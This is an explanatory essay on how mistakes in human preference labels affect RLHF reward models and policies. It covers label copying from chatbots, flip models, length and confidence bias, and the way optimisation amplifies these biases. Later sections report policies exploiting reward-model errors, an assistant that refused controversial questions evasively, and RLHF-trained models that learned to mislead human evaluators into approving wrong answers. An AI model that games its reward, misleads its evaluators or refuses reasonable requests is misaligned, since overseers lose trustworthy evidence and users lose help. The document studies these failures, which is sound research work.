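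Secret copying can also spoil tests of whether AI feedback is good enough, which usually compare a model's labels with human ones. If the "human" labels came from the same model, the two sets will match closely, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model judges as people do. Veselovsky and colleagues make the related point that research in general needs human data to check what language models produce.

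### If the chatbot is the better judge

Some evidence suggests that developers should welcome the chatbot's labels. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with MTurk workers who were given the same instructions for classifying tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by whether they were about content moderation. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of MTurk's price.

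"Accurate" here means matching the label that two trained political science students had agreed on. This is a reasonable standard for a task with written definitions, but it leaves out the texts that the students found hardest to agree on. ChatGPT's accuracy also varied between tasks, and on a simple question about whether tweets from 2023 were relevant, it was right only 59% of the time. Across all the tasks, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% at a less random one. These rates are far above its accuracy on some tasks, so it must often have repeated its own errors.

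The MTurk workers may also have been a weak comparison, because the researchers collected only two labels per text and didn't remove poor performers along the way. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, tested a more careful process. They had 415 MTurk workers sort 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". They screened the workers, removed poor performers after each batch, collected 20 labels per piece on each of two interfaces, and tried eight ways of combining the labels.

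The best combination matched a biomedical expert's labels 81.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4's lead over the best human process is small, especially since many of the disagreements with the expert involved ambiguous text. Careful management removed most of the chatbot's advantage, but only with a good method for weighting the workers, since simple majority voting never got above about 52%.

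Given these results, a copied label is probably better on many classification tasks than the one a careless worker would have given, and newer models have presumably widened the gap. But the objection about oversight remains. Gilardi and colleagues could establish that ChatGPT was accurate only because they had labels from people who hadn't relied on it. RLHF evaluators are supposed to supply the same kind of independent evidence about what people prefer and where a model goes wrong. If their labels come from a chatbot, the developer loses the means to discover the chatbot's mistakes, however few there are.

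Independent human labels can be valuable even when they are less accurate overall than a chatbot's. He and colleagues added GPT-4's labels to those of the workers, treating it as one more worker. With one of the two interfaces, two of the eight methods for combining labels then reached 87.5% and 87.0% accuracy, better than GPT-4 alone. The workers helped mainly because they were better at recognising findings, while GPT-4 was better at the other four categories. The other six methods did worse than GPT-4 alone, and the researchers needed the expert's labels to know which methods had worked.

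The improvement depended on the workers making different mistakes from GPT-4. He and colleagues can't rule out that some workers used a language model, but consider it unlikely because each piece took only seconds to label. If all the workers had copied GPT-4, combining the labels would not have improved on GPT-4's 83.6% accuracy, and the researchers would have spent $4,508 on workers for the same labels GPT-4 had produced for $122.

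## What random mistakes do to a reward model

When evaluators judge independently, some of their wrong labels are random mistakes, which favour either output equally often. These mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, so they do less harm than one might expect from how many there are. They still weaken the signal the reward model learns from, and they distort its scores in ways that more labels can't fix.

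### The symmetric flip model

The simplest model of random mistakes gives every label the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the outputs are. Suppose careful evaluators would choose output A with probability p. A label can favour A because the evaluator would choose A on reflection and records it correctly, or because the evaluator would choose B and records A by mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives

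$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

Under the basic conversion, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 16%. At that rate, an 80% preference for A appears in the labels as 70%. A reward model that fits those labels still scores A higher, but by 0.87 instead of 1.39.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the preferred output stays the same:

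$$p_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Mistakes shrink A's lead over an even split but can't reverse it while the error rate ε is below one half. At one half, each label is as likely to be wrong as right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, which would leave between 90% and 60% of the true lead.

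### The cost in extra labels

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Suppose careful evaluators prefer A 60% of the time, which is 10 points above an even split, and a developer wants enough labels for that lead to be twice its standard error. The developer needs 96 labels if none are mistaken. If 16% are mistaken, the lead shrinks to 6.8 points and the developer needs about 212.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so shrinking the lead to 1 − 2ε times its original size multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

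| Error rate | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The formula works best for fairly close preferences. For very lopsided ones the multiple is higher, but the developer needs few labels anyway.

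This changes the comparison between the careful evaluator, who was wrong 10% of the time, and the hurried one, who worked twice as fast and was wrong 20% of the time. Each careful label is worth 0.64 of a perfect one, and each hurried label is worth 0.36. The careful evaluator's 8.6 labels an hour are therefore worth about 5.5 perfect ones, while the hurried evaluator's 17.1 are worth about 6.2. A developer who pays by the hour would learn slightly more from the hurried evaluator, but one who pays $2 per comparison would learn much less per dollar. These results hold only if the extra mistakes are random.

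### Scores that no longer add up

Mistakes shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Evaluators who err 16% of the time will choose the better output at most 84% of the time, no matter how much better it is, and a rate of 84% corresponds to a score gap of only 1.66.

Suppose output A scores 1.39 higher than B, and B scores 1.39 higher than C. Score gaps add up in the Bradley–Terry formula, so A scores 2.77 higher than C, and careful evaluators would prefer it 94% of the time. With 16% errors, the labels favor A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.87, 0.87 and 1.39. But the first two gaps imply that A scores 1.73 higher than C, not 1.39.

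No set of scores fits all three recorded preferences exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts neighbouring outputs 0.76 apart and the outer pair 1.53 apart. The outputs are still in the right order, but every gap is too small.

A reward model can rank outputs in the wrong order if evaluators don't compare every pair. Suppose a fourth output, D, is better than C by 4, which also makes it better than A. Evaluators compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, but never A with D. Because of the 16% errors, the labels put D only 1.57 above C, while adding the gaps between A and B and between B and C puts A 1.73 above C. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will rank A above D, and collecting more labels for the same three pairs won't help. Real comparisons overlap more, and a reward model also learns from the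 text of the outputs, so the example shows only that such errors are possible.

Smaller gaps also move the policy less in the third step of RLHF if the developer keeps the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer who notices this can compensate by reducing the penalty.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers test these predictions by flipping a known share of the labels in a dataset and training a reward model on it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with four public datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

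That makes the worst cases look better than they are. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave 55%, just 5 points above guessing. The 78.9% came from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7%, perhaps because Meta had already used part of that data to train it.

The reward models' predictions also moved towards 50% as the share of flipped labels rose, which the flip model implies. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the reward model had been overconfident.

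Accuracy barely reflects this weakening because it depends only on which output scores higher. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and the size of the score gaps, using Anthropic's dataset and two reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. But its average score gap halved with 16.3% swapped, and the larger model's halved with 32.6%. The flip model predicts that small gaps will halve at 25% and larger ones a little earlier, which matches the general pattern but neither reward model closely.

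The test labels in this experiment also contain mistakes, which make the measured loss of accuracy smaller than the real one. If 16% of the test labels are wrong at random, a measured drop of 4.5 points corresponds to a real drop of about 6.6. The training data already contained mistakes before any labels were swapped, so a 10% swap rate doesn't mean that 10% of the labels were wrong.

Wu found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped at random, even though random swaps favour neither long nor short answers. As the labels become less reliable guides to quality, superficial features seem to account for more of the score.

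*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell from 84.3% without added noise to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% as the noise level rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. At 100%, where all the labels were random, it was 53.2%. A random label is right about half the time, so at the 50% level roughly 25% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions, perhaps because the safe answer is usually easier to identify.

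### Memorising individual wrong labels

The flip model assumes that the reward model averages over many labels. Developers often collect only one per comparison, and a large reward model may be able to fit that label without changing its scores elsewhere. Suppose A's correct score is 1.39 higher than B's, but the only label favours B. The loss is 1.61 if the reward model scores the pair correctly and 0.05 if it puts B ahead by 3, so training pushes it to memorise the mistake.

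Pan and colleagues argue that standard training makes this unavoidable. They show that if the label for an item x is wrong with probability ρ(x), the expected loss on that item splits into two parts:

$$\big(1-\rho(x)\big)\,L_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

The first part measures the reward model's error against the true label, and the second measures its error against wrong labels. They conclude that training forces the reward model to fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones, because it minimises the sum of the two parts.

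The formula implies only that a reward model minimising this expected loss exactly would predict the 70% in the recorded preferences, which is too low but still favours the right output. To reproduce particular wrong labels, the model would also need enough capacity and training to treat each comparison separately.

The flipping experiments showed little sign of memorisation. In Wu's tests, confident and correct predictions fell from 39% of held-out comparisons to almost none when half the labels were flipped, but confident wrong predictions didn't become more common. Shen and colleagues also saw predictions become less certain instead of reversing. But memorised labels would affect held-out comparisons only indirectly, and Wu's reward models were trained on each comparison just once. A direct test would be to train a reward model for several passes and then check its scores on the comparisons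 with flipped labels.

### Damage to the final policy

Users see the policy's answers, not the reward model's scores, so damage to the policy matters more. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this damage for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot answers. They trained a policy of 770 million parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They took the correct labels from a much larger "gold" reward model and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model.

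Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula relating the error rate to the amount of data needed explains the steep fall. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% makes a fixed set of labels worth a little over half as much, while raising it from 35% to 45% makes the set worth about a ninth as much.

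With 45% of labels wrong, training still helped, and the policy beat the starting model more than half the time. With 50% wrong, the policy did worse than the starting model. These results probably understate the harm that noise does in practice, because the same gold model supplied the correct labels and scored the policy. By that model's standard, the only errors in the labels were the ones the researchers added.

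Dubois, Li and colleagues, in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), built 13 simulated evaluators from OpenAI models and varied prompts, then randomly flipped 25% of the labels to make the evaluators more like people. They say the flips don't change the underlying reward function and only make it harder to learn. They are right about which output is preferred in each pair, but a standard reward model fitted to the flipped labels would still learn smaller and inconsistent gaps between the outputs' rewards.

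The flips reproduced a problem that also appears with human labels. As training raised the score the reward model gave the policy, the policy's win rate with human judges rose and then fell, because the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. The noisy simulated labels produced the same rise and fall when simulated evaluators judged the results. Labels from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt did not, and Dubois and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the added flips. Random mistakes can therefore do harm that appears only when a developer optimises hard against the reward model, and testing the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal that harm.

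People also judged policies trained on each kind of label against an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%, while the one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The 7-point difference can't be attributed to the flips alone, because the noisy labels also came from a mixture of models, some weaker than GPT-4. A policy trained on real human labels won 55%, even though people were much less consistent than GPT-4. Consistent labels evidently aren't enough if the preferences they reflect differ somewhat from those of the people judging the result.

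Wu tested a simpler way of using a reward model, which is to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers without training a policy. The advantage over a random pick shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and vanished at 50%. Even with corrupted reward models, the chosen answers' scores rose as the number of candidates grew. These rising scores aren't evidence of better answers, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight even when the scores are meaningless.

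### Do injected flips resemble human mistakes?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a random share of labels as a standard protocol, meant to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Uniform flips represent subjective disagreement poorly, because people with different tastes disagree about particular kinds of answer. They also represent carelessness only crudely, because a tired evaluator is more likely to choose wrongly between two similar summaries than between a good answer and gibberish.

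Newer work allows the error rate to vary between examples. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a wrong label depend on the content and on how the two outputs relate, and mentions distraction as one cause. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses both a constant error rate and one that is higher for examples that are harder to classify.

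The experimental results seem to conflict on whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues found that mistakes concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as mistakes spread uniformly at the same overall rate. But when Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping those of the pairs with the widest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while swapping those of the pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it.

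The two experiments produced different kinds of error, which may explain the discrepancy. In the work by Gao and colleagues, the better output always had at least an even chance of being preferred, however close the pair. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so the reward model was trained on consistently wrong labels for close pairs. Ordinary inattention would make those labels more random rather than reverse them all. So concentrated mistakes may be tolerable as long as the error rate stays below one half for every kind of comparison, not just on average.

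Some experiments study the mistakes already present in human labels instead of simulating them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preferences improved a reward model, and concluded that many of those labels were wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's dataset and 20% of a summarisation dataset. Policies trained with DPO after the flips improved more than those trained on the original labels. This suggests that the flips corrected more mistakes than they introduced, although they also made the labels agree better with a single model, which could make them easier to learn from.

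The closest comparison of human and simulated labels comes from robotics. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips, and the majority choice became the human label. The synthetic labels contained no flips, so they always favoured the clip that scored higher under a rule written for the task.

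In the first round, when human and synthetic labels covered the same clips, they matched 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. If the 42% mismatch for running had been random flips, 100 human labels would have been worth about three perfect ones. Yet the running policy trained on human labels did slightly better than the one trained on synthetic labels, scoring 1.01 against 0.96, where 1 is the performance of a policy trained directly on the scoring rule. Human labels also led to better scores for standing (0.66 against 0.54) and walking (0.87 against 0.69).

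Some of the mismatches were ties. People could call two clips equally good, while the synthetic labels always ranked one higher, even when both clips showed almost random flailing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties made the human labels more useful at this stage. A developer who treated every mismatch as a human error would have badly underestimated the usefulness of the human labels.

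The advantage reversed later in training. After the last of ten rounds of feedback, the policies trained on human labels averaged 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for those trained on synthetic labels. Random mistakes probably don't explain the reversal, because people agreed with one another more by then (Fleiss's kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45) and a majority vote of fifty people would have removed nearly all such mistakes. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the figure once its movements were already close to the target, a difficulty many of the fifty would have shared.

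## Mistakes that favour the same kind of answer

A majority vote of fifty people removes a mistake that a few of them make, but not one that most of them make. Evaluators' mistakes can be similar in two ways that are easy to confuse. They are directional if they tend to favour one type of answer, such as the longer one, and correlated if evaluators tend to make them on the same comparisons.

Evaluators' mistakes are directional if they favour one type of answer, and correlated if evaluators tend to make them on the same pairs. Either can happen without the other. Evaluators who skim may all drift towards longer answers, but if they skim at different moments, these directional mistakes fall on different pairs. A badly worded prompt may cause correlated mistakes by leading everyone to misread the same pair, yet over many such prompts the wrong labels may favour no particular type of answer.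 Evaluators who copy the same chatbot, or who work under the same stress, could make mistakes that are both directional and correlated.

### When most evaluators overlook the better answer

Casper and colleagues give an example in which every evaluator sees that answer A is worth 1. Answer B is worth 10, but 60% of the time evaluators overlook its merit and judge it to be worth 0. For instance, a user might ask for a holiday itinerary and mention that their passport expires in March. Answer A is a pleasant itinerary. Answer B is plainer, but its last line warns that the passport will expire before the trip ends. Evaluators who stop reading before that line pick A, and the rest pick B.

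The comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, so a reward model that fits them scores A about 0.41 higher, even though B is worth ten times as much. The large advantage that some evaluators saw in B counts no more in the labels than the small advantage that others saw in A. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with high median performance rather than high average performance. Here the median judgment of B is 0, which is below A's 1, but the average is 4.

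If evaluators scored each answer from 0 to 10 and the developer averaged the scores, B would win despite the same oversights. But scores bring other problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the work at OpenAI in which evaluators rated answers from 1 to 10. Two good evaluators often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the policy changed. When many ratings clustered around 7 and 8, evaluators could get past the quality filter with simple strategies. The researchers switched to asking which answer was best.

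When B is better but each evaluator is more likely to choose A, asking more people makes the majority less likely to be right. If three evaluators each independently have a 40% chance of choosing B, all three choose it 6.4% of the time and exactly two choose it 28.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 35% of the time. With five evaluators it is right 32% of the time, and with 25 it is right 15% of the time.

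The effect of voting depends on both the error rate and whether evaluators share their errors:

| | One evaluator is wrong | Majority of three is wrong, independent errors | Majority of three is wrong, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| Comparisons where most people overlook the better answer | 60% | 65% | 60% |

Voting does not remove errors that evaluators share, and it makes labels worse when errors are independent but more common than correct choices. OpenAI found that three-way votes matched the researchers more often than single labels did, but that result is an average over many comparisons. Voting could still have made the labels worse on some kinds of comparison.

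Casper and colleagues use the example to illustrate what they class as a fundamental limit of comparison feedback. They don't say why evaluators overlook B's merit. If the cause is skimming, as in the passport example, the labels are simple mistakes, because the evaluators would withdraw them after reading the last line.

### The same error rate with a tilt

Directional mistakes can do damage well before they outnumber correct labels. To drop the flip model's assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions, let p be the probability that careful evaluators would choose the shorter of two answers. Let ε<sub>S</sub> be the chance that someone who would choose the shorter answer on reflection records the longer one, and let ε<sub>L</sub> be the chance of the opposite mistake. The shorter answer then wins with probability

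$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-\varepsilon_S)\,p + \varepsilon_L\,(1-p)$$

Suppose skimming makes evaluators choose the wrong answer 27% of the time when the shorter answer is better, but only 5% of the time when the longer one is. If each type is better equally often, the average error rate is 16%. The shorter answer's win rate becomes 0.68p + 0.05, where p is its win rate without mistakes. Random mistakes at the same average rate would give 0.68p + 0.16. Both kinds of mistake shrink real differences equally, but the directional ones also lower every shorter answer's win rate by 11 percentage points.

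When careful evaluators would split evenly between a longer and a shorter answer, 61% of these labels favour the longer one. The labels would split evenly only if careful evaluators preferred the shorter answer 66% of the time. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of this bias but doesn't reduce it.

The agreement rate doesn't expose these mistakes either, and it makes the labels look slightly more reliable than if the mistakes were random. On comparisons with a right answer, two evaluators whose mistakes favour the same kind of answer agree about 76% of the time, compared with 73% for two who make random mistakes at the same average rate.

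### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues may have encountered a mistake that pushed evaluators' choices in the same direction. They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each. An evaluator saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The instructions were to favour summaries that were accurate, useful and clear on their own, and to penalise information that wasn't in the original, with no mention of copying.

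The resulting policy copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. Evaluators still preferred its summary to the poster's own for 96% of Reddit posts, by majority vote of three. On 55% of posts, they preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences to the trained policy.

The researchers measured how often two people picked the same summary out of four, and did the same for a second task in which evaluators chose the most cheerful continuation of a story:

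| Who made the choices | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two evaluators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and an evaluator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

When judging cheerful continuations, evaluators agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another, as we would expect if everyone applied the same standard and the evaluators were less careful. When judging summaries, evaluators agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers didn't.

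A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose both groups are trying to pick the same best summary and make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the other three. Agreement between a researcher and an evaluator should then exceed chance by the geometric mean of the amounts by which agreement within each group exceeds it. For summaries, that is √(0.21 × 0.36), or about 27 points, so they should agree about 52% of the time, but they actually agreed 38% of the time. The same calculation for cheerful continuations predicts 47%, and the observed 44% is well within the margin of error. The 14-point shortfall on summaries is larger than chance would often produce, though it could also arise if the two groups found different comparisons difficult.

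The paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and evaluators on summaries at 46%, but the breakdown in its appendix puts it at 38%. The appendix gives 46% for pairs of evaluators, so the main text's figure probably comes from the wrong row. If the main text is right, this table loses most of its evidence that evaluators shared a standard different from the researchers'.

Even the 38% agreement doesn't establish that the evaluators' shared standard was a liking for copied text, because the researchers measured it on summaries from the original model, before training had taught it to copy. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that evaluators can work quickly by checking mainly for copying, but they didn't observe anyone using this shortcut.

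The figures also don't show that evaluators were wrong to prefer copied text. The researchers checked 30 of the trained policy's Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. An evaluator who followed the instructions and penalised invented facts had good reason to choose the policy that copied. The posters' own summaries were also sometimes poor alternatives. For example, "Emma music gud yes very love magic" was the entire summary of a long, heartfelt post about a singer.

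A second experiment in the same paper shows that the policy's starting point also mattered. When Ziegler and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human summaries and then applied RLHF, it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time. Yet evaluators preferred the copying policy to this one on 80% of posts. They still favoured copied text, or the accuracy that came with it, but the second policy hadn't moved far enough from its starting point to exploit that preference.

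A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, attributed the problem to a disagreement about quality. Evaluators had thought the summaries were good, while the researchers had thought they were fairly poor. After OpenAI worked much more closely with its evaluators, simple copying did badly on Reddit posts, and the larger of the two main policies copied no more than the model it started from. These results support that explanation, but they don't show how much the evaluators contributed to the original failure, because the researchers also used larger models, started from a model that had learned from human summaries, and collected labels in batches instead of continuously.

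Stiennon and colleagues also found a case where evaluators who preferred copied text were mostly right. Their evaluators rated the first three sentences of news articles above the published highlights. The researchers examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, where this preference was strongest. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and added information that wasn't in the article in 10. A developer who assumed that any preference for copied text was laziness would have changed sound labels.

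Quality control based on agreement can strengthen a habit that evaluators share. Scale AI, which supplied the labels for the 2019 project, tested its freelancers on comparisons where several trusted evaluators had agreed, and removed those who did badly. If the trusted evaluators preferred copied sentences, the test would have removed people who didn't.

### Length, confidence and evasion

The advantage of longer answers is partly deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues had evaluators make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people which version was better without saying which was edited. They also checked which version their larger reward model scored higher.

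| Effect of the improving edit on length | People preferred the edit | Reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

People failed to prefer about 11% of the improvements that added words and 24% of those that removed them. These aren't pure error rates, because some of the edits may not have been real improvements. If we still put them into the formula for directional mistakes, people would choose the longer of two equally good summaries about 56% of the time, and the reward model would do so about 62% of the time. The reward model's bias toward longer summaries would be roughly double that of people, at 23 points compared with 12, even though it did as well as people when the edit added words.

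The same reward model could fail on very crude examples. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, it preferred the single title only 58% of the time. A smaller reward model did so 85% of the time, so greater size did not prevent the failure. Random mistakes can also increase a reward model's reliance on length. Wu found that randomly swapping labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score. A reward model trained on data with both kinds of mistake may therefore favour length more than the evaluators do.

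The trained policy wrote longer summaries than people had, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to evaluators' preferences. When they adjusted for length, the policy's win rate against human summaries fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length.

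Evaluators also tend to favour confident language. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models answer the same requests, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers carefully marked the errors in 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

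Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. Tone also led them to think that cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the model's normal tone, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, probably because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. An assertive tone may raise quality ratings, but good answers may also sound more assured, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine the direction of causation. The comparison of error counts is better evidence of a mistake, although the researchers who supplied the "expert" judgments knew what they were testing.

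Obvious carelessness doesn't explain the result well. A similar companion experiment included some answers to the wrong question, and evaluators rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. They were paying attention, but checking a fact takes more work than noticing that an answer is off topic. The evaluators also had no time limit, so the study doesn't show how much more a confident tone would sway people in a hurry.

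Casper and colleagues give evasive answers as their example of mistakes that evaluators share. The example comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They blame the evaluators' labels, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, but give no figure for how often this happened.

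These labels probably weren't simple mistakes. Anthropic had asked evaluators for the less harmful reply, and a refusal to engage is rarely harmful, so an evaluator who reread both replies would probably choose the evasive one again. For later evaluations, Anthropic told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The researchers say that this change narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between models trained only for helpfulness and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This suggests that the original instructions were at least partly to blame.

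How much evaluators favour evasive replies also depends on the request. Among the ten types of error that Hosking and colleagues considered, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Evaluators can therefore prefer a reply when judging harm but reject the same reply when judging usefulness, so a developer can't correct for evasiveness with a single adjustment.

### Why training the policy enlarges the tilt

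A small tilt in the labels can become a large one in the policy's behaviour, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best possible policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, r(y) is the reward model's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Reducing β lets the policy move further from the starting model to reach a high score.

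Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and careful evaluators would prefer the short one 60% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy writes the short answer, depending on the mistakes in the labels. The random mistakes occur 16% of the time in both directions, and the directional ones occur at the 27% and 5% rates from the skimming example.

| Penalty β | No mistakes | Random mistakes | Directional mistakes |
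|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 63% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 80% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 16% |

A weaker penalty still moves the policy towards the answer that careful people prefer when mistakes are random, but moves it away from that answer when they are directional. A developer who responds to weak results by optimising harder would therefore fix the problem only if the mistakes were random, and would otherwise worsen it.

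The values of β aren't directly comparable with those in real projects, because developers rescale their reward models' scores. Real training also stops before reaching the best possible policy, and real answers differ in more than length. But the direction of the effect depends only on which type of answer scores higher.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers gather new labels on the policy's own answers, features the reward model overrates become more common in the data, and features it underrates disappear. In the last row of the table, a policy that writes short answers 16% of the time would produce a pair with one short and one long answer in about 26% of comparisons, down from 50% at the start. Evaluators would have fewer chances to show that they prefer the short answer, even if they had all become careful.

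A mistaken preference can also arise from a pattern that usually holds. Casper and colleagues point out that if the starting model's confident answers are more often correct, a reward model can learn to reward confidence itself. The policy can then learn to sound confident without being accurate.

Developers can notice some of this by asking people to judge the policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, optimising each more strongly than the last. As optimisation increased, evaluators liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The evaluators noticed the decline because they didn't make the same errors as the reward model. If evaluators and the reward model share an error, the policy can exploit it and human approval will keep rising.

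### Approval without accuracy

To see whether this happens, researchers need tasks where they can measure correctness without relying on evaluators' impressions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People with no time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, and a large set of automatic tests determined whether it worked.

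The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks to judge answers to questions about passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. In each task, they judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions or problems, without knowing which version had produced each output. For the passage questions, the study used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

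| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the arguments led them towards the wrong option.

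Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the set-up, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a few gullible people. The result for programs only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though (p = 0.049, with ten evaluators). Evaluators also don't seem to have put in less effort. They used their full three minutes on passage questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem is flaws in the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

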